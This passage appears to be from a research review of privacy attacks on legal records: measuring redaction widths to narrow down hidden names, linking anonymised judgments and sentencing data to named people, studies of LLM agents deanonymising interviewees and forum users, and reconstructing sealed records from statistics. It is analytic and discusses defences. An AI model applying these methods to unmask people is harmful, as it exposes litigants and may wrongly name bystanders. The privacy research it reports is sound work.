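where p is the probability of each distinguishable trace and the sum runs over all of them. For the four surnames above, if they are equally likely, the total uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Half the time the gap is 4,208 units wide, and each of the other two widths turns up a quarter of the time. The leak is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The outsider guesses correctly 75% of the time, by naming Hill or Ward when the width is unique and choosing at random between Reed and Beck otherwise.

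Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a redacted surname. Since 2^13 is 8,192, they say this is enough to pick one person out of 8,000. That holds only if every candidate leaves a different trace. If names fell at random into 8,192 equally common traces, the true name among 8,000 would have about one accidental match on average and would be unique only about 38% of the time. On a list of 50 people, the chance of any accidental match is about 0.6%. The same redaction may therefore protect a name fairly well against someone searching the whole population, but hardly at all against someone who knows that the hidden person worked in a particular office.

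Dividing the 3.9 million possible combinations of a first initial and an American surname by 8,192 (2^13) leaves about 476 candidates. The published paper gives 200, which would take a little over 14 bits. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022), the earlier version, gives about 500.

To measure the leak, the researchers placed names in lines of New York Times text, simulated the redaction and recorded the trace each name left. They weighted names by their frequency in the voter rolls of three states, which gives a surname 13.1 bits of uncertainty and a full name 19.6. The simulated outsider always guessed the most common name that fitted the trace. The table gives results for 10-point type.

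| Font and source of the PDF | Surname: bits leaked (of 13.1) | Surname: correct guess | Full name: bits leaked (of 19.6) | Full name: correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.7 | not reported | 3.1 | not reported |
| Times New Roman, no shifts (as from Google Docs) | 7.8 | 28% | 9.2 | 4% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 13.8 | 20% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% | 13.2 | 16% |
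| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | 15.9 | 38% |

The 15.9 bits in the last row leave 3.7 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to about 13 equally likely names. A random choice among 13 names would be right 8% of the time, but the outsider is right 38% of the time because some traces fit only one name and because common names are good guesses. People with unusual names are safer in this test than the average suggests, since the outsider will pick a more common name whenever one fits.

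A deposition's index can also leak information about redacted words. In an alphabetical index of 4,000 different words, a hidden entry has about 4,000 possible positions, so its position can leak up to 12 bits, about as much as the spacing in a Word document. The page numbers listed with the entry add more information.

### Results on real documents

Real redactions were harder to recover than simulated ones. The researchers looked for short redactions that were clearly names, came first on their line and sat on a page that matched Word's spacing exactly. They found 711 in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, 58 in reports by inspectors general and 9 in an archive of national security documents. They found none in the 25,000 court documents that mentioned the word "redacted". Searching the rest of the court archive would have taken too much computation, but they confirmed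 that some historically important court files were vulnerable. The study therefore directly measures the copy-and-paste failure in court records but leaves open how often the spacing leak occurs there.

Of the 769 names in the first two groups, 421 matched nothing on the list. Only three matched exactly one name. All three were in the Freedom of Information Act documents, where half of the successful searches left 494 or more candidates.

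Even a list of matches may not contain the true name. In court documents that still had text under the redaction boxes, the researchers found that only 28% of the hidden names took a form their list covered. They should therefore have found no match for about 72% of names, but the actual figure was 55%. They attribute the 17-point difference to false matches. Since only 45% of names produced any matches, more than a third of the apparent successes may have consisted entirely of wrong names, assuming that agencies write names the same way court filings do. Hand checks found no such case, but they covered only eight documents.

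The researchers also took exposed names from court documents, deleted them properly and ran their software on the result. The true name was always among the matches. In two cases where the name was the only hidden text on the line, the software returned 24 and 210 candidates. The true names were the 14th and 127th most common in their lists, so guessing the most common name would have been wrong both times. Bland and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way of ruling names out. It can identify someone only when another source has already narrowed the list without excluding the right person.

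### Whether language models guess better

A language model could narrow the list of candidates by reading the surrounding sentences. Bland and colleagues found this imprecise with the models of the time, which are now several generations old. Today's models are much better at using context, but no one seems to have directly measured how much better they guess redacted words in court files.

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) note in *RedacBench* that modern models readily extract sensitive information from ordinary text. They built a test from 514 documents and 187 security policies, with 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the documents, and checked which could still be inferred after redaction. More advanced models removed sensitive information more thoroughly but still struggled to preserve the rest. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning*,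 Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) judge a redaction by estimating the probability that someone could reconstruct the hidden information from the remaining text. Both studies measure what can be inferred from context, which is a better standard than checking whether words are blacked out. But they test models as redactors, and do not show how well a model recovers a name from a filing.

There is a good reason to expect the combination of context and width to be strong. If P(w) is the probability that the context gives to a word w, then measuring the gap changes it to

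P(w) / (sum of P over all words that fit the gap),

for every w that fits, and to zero for the rest. Suppose the surrounding text makes Reed 3% likely and Beck 0.3%, and spreads the rest over names of other widths. Neither the context nor the width identifies anyone. Together they put Reed at 3/3.3, or 91%.

The Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers a program called X-ray that detects text left under redaction boxes. In a December 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a commenter who appeared to be one of its developers expected AI combined with font measurements to be powerful, and knew of no redaction system that protected against it. This is an informed opinion rather than a test result. The 91% also depends on the 3% and 0.3% being right. A model trained on a lot of press coverage may overestimate how likely a famous name is, and the width of the redaction will not correct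 the error if that name fits.

### Recommended fixes and their limits

The safest fix is to change the text before making the PDF. The National Security Agency instructs staff to replace the sensitive words in the original Word document with meaningless text, such as a row of x's, before converting it. If the replacement has a standard length, the PDF contains no trace of the original words' letters or width. But this requires the original document, which a court or an online archive often lacks. It also moves the surrounding text, and Bland and colleagues note that legal rules may forbid changing anything outside the redaction.

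Turning the page into an image destroys the tiny shifts but only blurs the width. In the researchers' test, exact widths leaked about 11 bits about a name, and scanning at 300 dots per inch reduced that to about 8. Eight bits can still separate names into roughly 250 groups, which is plenty against a list of 50 people. The researchers call these figures a lower bound, because the shading of individual pixels may reveal more. If staff scan a page, run text recognition and then redact, the recognised text can leak its spacing, so they should redact first. Images also cause problems for readers. None of the 4,085 Epstein files that Wyatt examined could meet accessibility standards, and the searchable text was often garbled.

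Converting the text to a font like Courier limits the leak to the number of letters, which is less than 5 bits. Many of the Epstein files are in Courier, and Wyatt notes that a reader can still count the hidden characters by comparing them with the lines above and below. Digits have equal widths in nearly every font, so measuring a redaction's width doesn't reveal the Social Security and account numbers that federal rules require filers to redact, but it can reveal the names those rules also cover.

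Bland and colleagues advise redacting the whole line, or at least enough neighbouring words to make the missing text hard to guess. That conflicts with the line-by-line review that most appeals courts expect. A judge who follows that review carefully will tend to hide one name and publish the rest of the sentence, and the spacing method works best on redactions like that. A judge could reasonably withhold a little more because a gap is short, but would have to give that reason on the record.

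Software makers could remove much of the leak by default. By 2023 Microsoft and Adobe had acknowledged that the attacks were possible, but to the researchers' knowledge had not made changes that would significantly help. Later fixes also can't protect files that people have already downloaded. Even a fixed file still contains the remaining sentences, and what they describe is sometimes enough to identify a person, even in a judgment published without names.

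## Linking anonymised judgments and sentencing data to named people

American courts usually publish judgments with the parties' names. Courts in the European Union and Switzerland usually remove the names of everyone involved, but the rest of the judgment has to remain readable, so it may still mention that the claimant grows hops and chairs a rowing club. An outsider can undo the anonymisation by finding a named person with the same details elsewhere. This method, called linkage, matches a record without a name to a named one through details that both contain. It also works on tables of data, such as the records that the U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes for each person sentenced in federal court.

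### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a court publishes a judgment about a veterinary practice and hides the firm's name. The judgment still mentions that the practice is in Kelm, opened in 2011 and has three employees. A public business directory (all of this is invented) lists five practices in the region:

| Practice | Town | Opened | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Kelm | 2011 | 3 |
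| Birch | Kelm | 2011 | 8 |
| Cedar | Kelm | 2014 | 3 |
| Dogwood | Lunde | 2011 | 3 |
| Elm | Kelm | 2014 | 8 |

Four practices are in Kelm, three opened in 2011 and three have three employees, so no single detail identifies the firm. Any two details leave two candidates, and only Alder fits all three details. A second judgment, about a practice in Kelm that opened in 2014, would fit both Cedar and Elm, so a careful outsider would not name either.

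The match to Alder depends on the directory being complete. If a sixth practice with the same details never registered, the judgment may be about that one. The outsider needs to check the match against a detail that wasn't used to make it. If the judgment mentions a burst pipe in March 2019 and the local paper reported one at Alder that month, the match is much more likely to be right, because few practices would share that detail by chance. If the paper dated the burst pipe to April, the match is doubtful.

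The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose there are N people, and fractions p₁, p₂ and so on of them share each detail. If the details are independent, the expected number of other people who fit by accident is

(N − 1) × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose a person in a town of 50,000 has an occupation that one person in 500 has, a birth year that one in 40 shares and a hobby that one in ten shares. On average, about 0.25 other people in the town would match all three details, and the chance that nobody else does is about 78%. A fourth detail that one person in ten shares raises this chance to about 98%. Real details are often related, as age and occupation are, and then each new one rules out fewer people.

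*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Sweeney's classic finding that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. The share is so high because 80 years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, more than the number of residents in most American postcodes. The paper also cites a classic study by de Montjoye and colleagues, in which four points of place and time singled out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

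### Matching against official lists

Linkage works best when the second source is a complete official list. In 2019 Vokinger and Mühlematter examined appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, brought between 2000 and 2018, against drug prices set by the Federal Office of Public Health. The court had hidden the names of the companies and drugs, but the researchers identified them in 84% of cases, according to Kettiger (2022), in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*. They linked details left in the rulings to the health office's data, with an hour for each ruling, according to Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*.

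These were companies and products in a narrow type of case with one obvious source to search, so the 84% is a poor guide to how often an outsider could name a private person. Other researchers identified companies in Swiss procurement rulings by matching project numbers to a public database of tenders, as Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) recount in *Anonymity at Risk?*

The largest linkage of American court data aimed to identify judges. The Sentencing Commission's records contain a good deal about each defendant and sentence but omit the judge. In *JUSTFAIR*, Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020) joined these records to public data from the Federal Judicial Center's case database, PACER and two sources of information about judges, one of them Wikipedia, so that the public could compare judges.

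The researchers matched records as in the veterinary example, using details that appear in both the Commission's records and the Center's, such as the court, the date and the punishment. They accepted a match only if exactly one of the Center's records had the same combination and both records cited at least one of the same criminal statutes. Of 1,245,827 usable sentencing records, 860,220 (69%) met both conditions. The matched record supplied a docket number, and the docket usually identified the judge. Some courts don't show the judge's initials on the docket, and the researchers lost those cases. Their final database has 595,850 records from 2001 to 2018.

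To check the database, they drew 400 court opinions at random from an online archive and found 157 of the cases in it. The database had the right judge for 154 of them, or 98%. In the other three, a different judge had taken over after sentencing. This check covers only the last part of the chain, the match between case and judge, so it could not expose a sentencing record attached to the wrong case. The uniqueness rule and the shared statute protect against that error.

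A unique match can be wrong when the person's true record is missing, because someone else's record may then look like the only match. The researchers had to drop incomplete records from the Center's data, including any whose sentence the Center marks as sealed. They dropped only about 3,700 of 1.46 million records, so this error should be rare.

A docket also names the defendant, so the same method ties a name to whatever else the Commission recorded about that person. This is one reason that making dockets look alike cannot fully protect cooperators. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *JUSTFAIR Datasheet*, the database includes the defendants' names, and nobody notified them or asked for their consent. Ciocanel and colleagues defend the project by arguing that the public may attend these sentencings but cannot attend hundreds of thousands of them. They urge the government to publish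 the full data with the judges identified, which would have served their purpose without anyone linking defendants to dockets.

### The German experiment

Most judgments have no official list to match against, so an outsider must search the web. Deuber and colleagues tested how well amateurs could do this. They selected 50 decisions by German state courts in civil and criminal cases, containing 484 hidden items such as names, cities, dates and web addresses. They left out the federal courts, whose cases get more press coverage. Fifty-four law students, most with almost no experience of such work, each worked on about four decisions, with at most 35 minutes per decision.

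For 184 of the 484 items, or 38%, at least one student was fairly confident of the answer. The researchers didn't have the original decisions either, so two of them looked for sources that would rule out every other candidate. They confirmed 120 items, a quarter of the total. Counting each student's answer separately, they could check 294 confident answers and found 262 correct, so about one in nine was wrong. The students had rated their confidence at 5.4 out of 6 on average.

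More than half of the confirmations depended on other details the court had left in the text, for example that an unnamed athlete came fifth in a named tournament. About a third of the sources were court decisions, either the attacked decision itself or a related one, because courts had hidden an item in one place and left it visible in another. Initials protected identities least. They made up 23% of the items available to the students but 45% of the confirmed answers, and some German courts still hold that initials are enough to make a party anonymous.

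The 25% figure overstates the danger to individuals, since many of the hidden items were companies, cities or public authorities. People's names made up 37% of the available items but only 24% of the confirmed answers. The researchers also chose the decisions to cover every method of anonymising, so the sample doesn't represent German judgments in general.

Human attackers were less successful in newer tests. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes an experiment with ten district court judgments, chosen because they contained many revealing details. Six people tried to identify the parties, again with a limit of 35 minutes per judgment, and none identified a private individual. They did identify an insurance company from the format of its reference number and a city from its rent index. They also produced many false matches, including an accident reported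 in the press that closely resembled the one in the judgment but had happened exactly a month earlier or later.

Zero successes in ten is limited evidence. If the true success rate for such judgments were one in four, a test of ten would still produce none about 6% of the time. But a plausible explanation for the difference from the earlier experiment is that district courts hear everyday disputes between people about whom there is little information online. Evert's team also tested 17 more prominent judgments that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable, after replacing names, places and dates with realistic invented ones. A few attacks still succeeded, mostly through press coverage of the case.

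### Language models in 2023

Nyffenegger and colleagues were apparently the first to test language models on this task. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knew who the people were, checked the models' guesses. On 7,673 of the court's rulings from 2019, only two small models trained on legal texts identified anyone, and they found a single person. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave no credible guess, but the researchers tried it on only 50 rulings. It responded that the person did not appear in the text, which could reflect ignorance or a reluctance to name people, and the experiment can't show which.

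GPT-4 did far better on Wikipedia biographies than on Swiss judgments. The researchers masked the subject's name in 10,000 biographies, paraphrased the text and gave the models the first 1,000 characters. With five guesses, GPT-4 produced at least part of the right name 71% of the time, compared with 11% for a program that always guessed common names. The scoring was generous, since a correct first name alone would count, but that doesn't explain the gap between 71% and almost nothing on the Swiss judgments. The likely reason is that the models had learned much more about people with Wikipedia pages than about Swiss litigants.

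A third experiment came closer to linkage. The researchers connected seven rulings to news reports by hand and collected about 2,000 articles, half of them irrelevant. No single article was enough to identify the person in a ruling, but several together were. Without the articles, no model named anybody. When software picked out the five most relevant extracts and passed them to GPT-4 with a summary of the ruling, GPT-4 named five of the seven people, though only one of them in full. It missed the two that the humans had found easiest.

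The models of 2023 could therefore link judgments to named people once someone had gathered the right articles. In this experiment people gathered them by hand, and Nyffenegger and colleagues could not afford to use the whole news archive. They thought that someone who used all of it might identify people on a large scale, but only with considerable resources.

### Agents with web search

By 2026 language models could do the gathering too, working as agents that search the web, read the results and search again by themselves. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which a scientist appeared to discuss published work and had agents look for the publication. They found it in six cases. Some of the publications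 were theses, which have one author and so identified the scientist outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Li checked the agent's matches by comparing methods, results, timelines and team composition, and rejected one of the seven with the highest confidence. Lermen and colleagues later ran a different agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged nine of its eleven answers correct. Neither study had a list of the true names, so these are careful judgements rather than confirmed identifications. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

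Lermen and colleagues got firmer figures by starting with people whose identities they knew. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

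The newest test shows how much depends on whom the attacker is looking for. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and had web pages about them. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without web search, from what they had learned in training. When the researchers masked the remaining names of places and organisations, at least one model still succeeded on 85% of a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify. Plausible false details protected people better, halving the average accuracy. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). That is a minimum, because the number they missed is unknown, but the rate was probably lower mainly because many of those interviewed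 have little about them online.

### What this implies for judgments

Nobody appears to have repeated the Swiss test on court decisions with a current agent. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) still cites the 2023 study for the risk that language models pose to anonymised rulings, and Evert's tests used human attackers.

The near-zero rate from 2023 is no longer good evidence that rulings are safe. The strongest model saw very few of them and had no access to the web. Once it had the articles, it succeeded on most of the seven linkable cases. Judgments also tend to contain exact dates, sums of money and unusual events, which are better search terms than most details people mention in an interview. At the prices in the two agent studies, a run over all 7,673 Swiss rulings would cost between $4,000 and $31,000.

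The 2026 success rates don't apply to judgments either. A scientist's paper is public, indexed by search engines and written in the same technical vocabulary as the interview, whereas the articles in the Swiss experiment came from a proprietary news archive. The person in a tenancy dispute may appear nowhere online, in which case the agent has no correct match to find and may name the wrong person.

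A calculation shows how much this matters. In another of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News users against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, and set the system to answer only when it was very confident. It found 45.1% of the users, and 99% of its answers were right. That means it named a wrong person for about 0.46% of users. Every user in this test had a match to find. If only a fraction m of the targets have one, and the rate of wrong answers stays the same, the share of answers that are right is

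0.451 × m / (0.451 × m + 0.0046).

If one target in ten has a true match, 91% of the answers are right. At one in a hundred, about 50% are right, and at one in a thousand, about 9%. The rate of wrong answers might be higher in practice for people with no true match, since the system has only wrong candidates to choose from. An agent run on everyday judgments could therefore name as many bystanders as actual litigants, unless somebody checks each match.

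Under German and EU law, a decision counts as anonymous if recovering the hidden details would take unreasonable time, cost and labour. Deuber and colleagues' students needed about 33 minutes and €7 per decision. The researchers argue that if so little effort were unreasonable, almost everything would count as anonymous. Agents have since cut an attempt to minutes and, in Li's study, to less than 50 cents. As the cost falls, a judgment that met the standard when published may stop meeting it after copies are in circulation.

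### What courts lose by publishing less

Courts could respond by publishing fewer decisions or removing more from them, but German case law obliges them to publish so that people can find out how judges interpret the law and the public can keep a check on them. Yet Deuber and colleagues report that only 2.3% of German decisions in the previous decade reached the free official portals, and Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, gives a figure of 1.3%. AKIF (2026), a report for Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners, suggests that the work of anonymising is one reason. Fear of liability for a leak may be another, according to Nyffenegger and colleagues.

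Removing more detail can also make a ruling's reasoning impossible to follow. A ruling on medical negligence, for example, may depend on whether the doctor was a specialist. Withholding judgments would not prevent every harm either. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite at least 18 requests by convicted people in Switzerland to change their names over a decade, which they attribute to careless media reporting. The researchers hoped that their low success rate would encourage courts to publish more, but that argument has weakened as models have improved.

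Courts could use automation to publish more judgments without more staff. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert explains that software trained on one narrow type of judgment finds about 99% of direct identifiers, such as names and addresses. Human redactors also overlook names, and they grow less attentive when they only check a good program's work. The software's misses tend to cluster. In Evert's example, the program overlooked a witness called Wiese, the German word for "meadow", throughout a judgment.

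An anonymisation tool that finds every name can still leave identifying details in a judgment, such as an athlete's fifth-place finish. In *KI-Instrumente zur Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen weiterentwickeln!* (2026), Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners (IFK) welcomed AI tools as a way to widen public access and named re-identification among the problems developers should keep working on.

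Courts can also try to re-identify people in their own judgments before publishing them. Deuber and colleagues suggest that staff work in pairs, with one anonymising a decision and the other briefly trying to undo it. Nyffenegger and colleagues recommend regular tests with language models. Wen and Li found that the record of an agent's successful search helps to locate the phrases that revealed the person's identity, so an editor could remove those and keep the rest. Unlike an outsider, a court knows the right name and can tell a true match from a false one. It could then hold back the few judgments that fail and publish the others.

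## Reconstructing sealed records from published statistics

A court that seals a case may still include it in its statistics, and subtraction can then reveal part of what the file contains. Suppose a court reports 12 sentences for the year, with an average of 41 months. Eleven of the cases are public, and their sentences total 402 months. All 12 sentences total 12 × 41 = 492 months, so the sealed one is 492 − 402 = 90 months. Working out the contents of hidden records from published material is called reconstruction. Here it requires only a total that includes the sealed case and the figures for all the other cases.

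Rounding makes the reconstruction less precise. If the court rounded the average to the nearest month, the true average lies between 40.5 and 41.5, the total between 486 and 498, and the sealed sentence between about 84 and 96 months. The width of this range is the number of cases multiplied by the rounding unit, here 12 × 1 month. With 120 cases, the range would be 120 months wide and almost useless, but reporting the average to one decimal place would narrow it to 12 months.

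A second sealed case does more to protect both. If the ten public sentences total 362 months, the two hidden ones total 130, and they could be 65 and 65 or 10 and 120. Auxiliary information can undo some of this protection. If the law sets a minimum of 60 months for both offences, each sentence must be between 60 and 70. Either defendant can also subtract his own sentence from 130 to learn the other's exactly.

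Updated figures can expose sealed records in the same way. If a court publishes a running total in March and again in June, the difference covers only the cases decided in between, which may include just one sealed case.

### Overlapping tables

A common precaution is to publish no figure about a single case. It fails when several tables cover the same cases in different groupings. Suppose a district has four sealed cases, A, B, C and D, and an outsider has already subtracted all the public ones from its tables. These totals remain:

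| Group | Sealed cases in it | Total months |
|---|---|---|
| Northern office | A, B | 70 |
| Southern office | C, D | 110 |
| Fraud | A, C | 50 |
| Drugs | B, D | 130 |
| Guilty pleas | A, D | 100 |
| Trials | B, C | 80 |

Every total covers two cases. The three totals that include A add up to 220, which counts A's sentence three times and each of the others once. All four sentences add up to 70 + 110 = 180. The difference, 40, is twice A's sentence, so A received 20 months, B 50, C 30 and D 80. Without the last two rows, which come from the table of pleas and trials, A's sentence could have been anything from 0 to 50 months and none of the four could be determined, even though that table looks no more revealing than the others.

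In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) uses a similar example of breweries and bottling firms in two towns to argue that merging small categories can make statistics less useful and still fail to protect confidentiality. Dwork is a Harvard computer scientist who co-invented differential privacy.

### The theorem of Dinur and Nissim

In 2003 the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim worked out how much of a database an outsider can reconstruct when the published figures contain errors. Their database has n records, each holding a 0 or a 1, such as 1 for a prison sentence and 0 for any other. The outsider asks how many records in various groups hold a 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to E.

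If the outsider gets an answer for every possible group, and each answer is within E of the true count, the outsider can reconstruct the list with at most 4E mistakes. The outsider looks for any list of 0s and 1s that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list does. If the list the outsider finds were wrong in more than 4E places, it would have either more than 2E false 1s or more than 2E false 0s. For the group made up of exactly those false 1s or false 0s, the true count and the count from the outsider's list would differ by more than 2E, so they could not both be within E of the published answer. With 1,000 records and answers that are off by up to 10, at least 96% of the outsider's list is right.

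Nobody can ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 records, since there are 2^1000 of them. The more important half of the theorem needs far fewer questions. According to *Digital Privacy Under Attack*, a 2023 survey, a computer can find a nearly correct list in reasonable time from on the order of n log² n questions about random groups, provided that the errors are of smaller order than √n. Dinur and Nissim called this "blatant non-privacy", according to the survey.

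Intuitively, the square root arises because chance differences between the counts for random groups are typically on the order of √n, and these differences contain the information about who is in each group. For 1,000 records, √n is about 32. Errors much smaller than that leave the differences visible, while larger errors hide them. Rounding to the nearest whole number therefore offers almost no protection against an outsider who can ask enough questions.

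*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the theorem doesn't mean anyone can uniquely reconstruct every database. The theorem assumes an outsider who chooses the questions and knows which records each answer covers. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) relaxes the first assumption by extending the method to ordinary statistics that relate a sensitive field, such as a disease, to harmless ones, such as age and postcode. The outsider must still know the harmless fields for everybody, which the review *Anonymization* describes as an important limitation in practice.

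That limitation matters less for courts than for hospitals. Dockets list the defendant, judge, office and charge in almost every case, so an outsider often knows all but a few entries in the table.

The method has also worked against a commercial product. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack on Diffix, which answered statistical questions about a confidential database and added random error, or noise, to each answer. Diffix let its users choose the questions, which readers of a printed table cannot do.

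### The attack on the 2010 census

The U.S. Census Bureau ran the best-known reconstruction test on its own published tables. For the 2010 census, it released more than 150 billion statistics, most of them about individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. It protected the data mainly by swapping some households' records between places before producing the tables.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to try to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people. They treated every published number as an equation about the hidden records, as in the example of the four sentences, and had software find whole-number solutions. They had about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 per person. For a block with one resident, this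 takes a minute by hand, because one table gives the person's race, another the sex and age group, and a third the ethnicity.

They then used the software to calculate how different two solutions for the same block could be. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the maximum difference was zero, so only one set of records fits the tables. Anyone can confirm this without access to confidential data. The result holds for age in 38 groups, because most block tables gave age in ranges. It also describes the records after swapping, so even a unique reconstruction can attach the wrong household to a block.

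The researchers attached names by matching the rebuilt records to commercial marketing data on block, sex and age, then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against the true census answers.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its early results with guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks of realistic sizes, drew ages and sexes at random, and found that 52.6% of the draws matched someone on the block. Assigning everyone on a block its most common race and ethnicity would be correct 77.8% of the time, so chance alone should produce a match rate of about 0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9%. They also found that the Bureau's match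 rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones, although reconstruction should work best in small blocks. Lucky matches are more common in large blocks.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and each would assign different identities.

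Abowd and colleagues answered both objections. On uniqueness, they pointed to the 97 million records that have no possible alternative once age is grouped. Muralidhar's objection still holds where exact ages matter, because the tables don't determine them for most adults. Comparing exact ages also explains much of the low match rate. The reconstructed records matched the true census file for 46.6% of people on exact age and 91.9% on grouped age.

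They conceded the critics' point about chance for the population as a whole, then looked at the people for whom guessing fails. These people differed in race or ethnicity from the most common one on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with a single solution. The table shows how often each method, using the commercial data, was correct for the people it matched.

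| Method | Everyone | Unusual people in blocks with one solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guess at random in the block's proportions | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Reconstruction did worse than the simplest guess overall but far better for the people who stood out. Both sides' figures are therefore correct, but the second column is the better measure of harm. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own record. If everyone on a block is white, an outsider can infer a resident's race whether or not that person answered the census, so the inference is not a breach. By the same standard, a sealed sentence of 60 months is not exposed when every defendant convicted of the same offence receives 60 months.

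Fewer people are at risk than the number of rebuilt records suggests. Of these 3.4 million unusual people, the attack got about 560,000 right with the commercial data and 2.3 million right with a perfect list of names, addresses, sexes and ages. Most of its misses with the perfect list happened because swapping had altered the records.

Those counts also required the Bureau's confidential file, which an outsider would not have. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the census, reports no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. The lack of documented cases offers limited reassurance, since someone who did it for private gain would have little reason to announce it.

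### What court statistics would allow

No published study appears to have reconstructed sealed court records from official statistics. According to *Anonymization*, the census attack is the only documented success of this kind, in any field, against statistics that a publisher had fixed in advance. The danger to sealed cases is therefore inferred from arithmetic and the census attack, and it depends on what courts publish.

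Federal sentencing tables have some of the features needed for reconstruction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* breaks down sentences by district, and the number of people sentenced in each district ranges from 17 to 10,416. If a district with 17 sentences reported its average to one decimal place, and 16 of the sentences were public, a reader could calculate the remaining one to within a range of 1.7 months. The Commission also issues quarterly updates and runs an online tool that filters the data by year, place and individual characteristics. Unless the tool withholds results for small groups, readers can use it to create their own overlapping tables, as Dinur and Nissim's outsider does.

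The Commission's figures draw on presentence reports, the confidential background studies that probation officers write for judges. In fiscal 2025 it received these reports in 63,049 cases. Reconstruction is probably not the main risk, though, because the Commission already publishes a file of individual records, which an outsider can try to link to names.

Federal law requires judges and prosecutors to report wiretap orders, and the courts' annual Wiretap Report lists individual orders in its appendices, with details such as the offence, the length of the surveillance and the number of people overheard. The orders stay sealed, but a reader can compare the listed details with later prosecutions.

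Subtraction is more useful against a publisher that releases only summaries, such as a small state court whose annual report gives the average award in its civil settlements. As in the opening example, the outsider needs exact or lightly rounded figures, nearly all the other cases, and confidence that the total includes the sealed one. The last condition is easy to overlook, because subtraction still produces a number if the court's statistician left the sealed case out or counted it in the following year, and the outsider can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

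### Telling whether someone is in a total

An outsider may also want to know whether a particular person's record contributed to a statistic at all. In the classic test, from genetics, Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even when that person had supplied less than 0.1% of it.

They compared three numbers at each of many thousands of places where people's DNA commonly varies. Y is the person's own value at that place, M is the frequency of the variant in the mixture, and P is its frequency in a reference population. At each place they calculated

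|Y − P| − |Y − M|,

which is positive when the person resembles the mixture more than the reference population. They averaged the results and divided by the standard error. A score near zero is what one expects from an outsider, and a large positive score indicates that the person is in the mixture.

A single place gives almost no information. In a pool of n people, one person's record moves each average by only 1/n of the distance between that person's value and the average. The accidents of who else is in the pool move it by about √n times as much. But the person's own contribution always pushes towards that person's values, while the accidents push in either direction and partly cancel. Over m independent places, the contributions add up in proportion to m, and the accidents only in proportion to √m. In a simplified version of the test, a member's score therefore stands about

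√(m/n)

standard deviations above a non-member's.

For a pool of 1,000 people, one place gives a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to be useful. With 10,000 places the gap is 3.2, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate has a true positive rate of about 80%. With 100,000 places the two groups hardly overlap.

Geneticists had been publishing the frequencies of variants among patients with a given disease, assuming that an average over hundreds of people hid each of them. Someone who had a person's DNA profile could now learn whether that person was among the patients. The National Institutes of Health removed such pooled data from open access the same year, but restored most of it a decade later.

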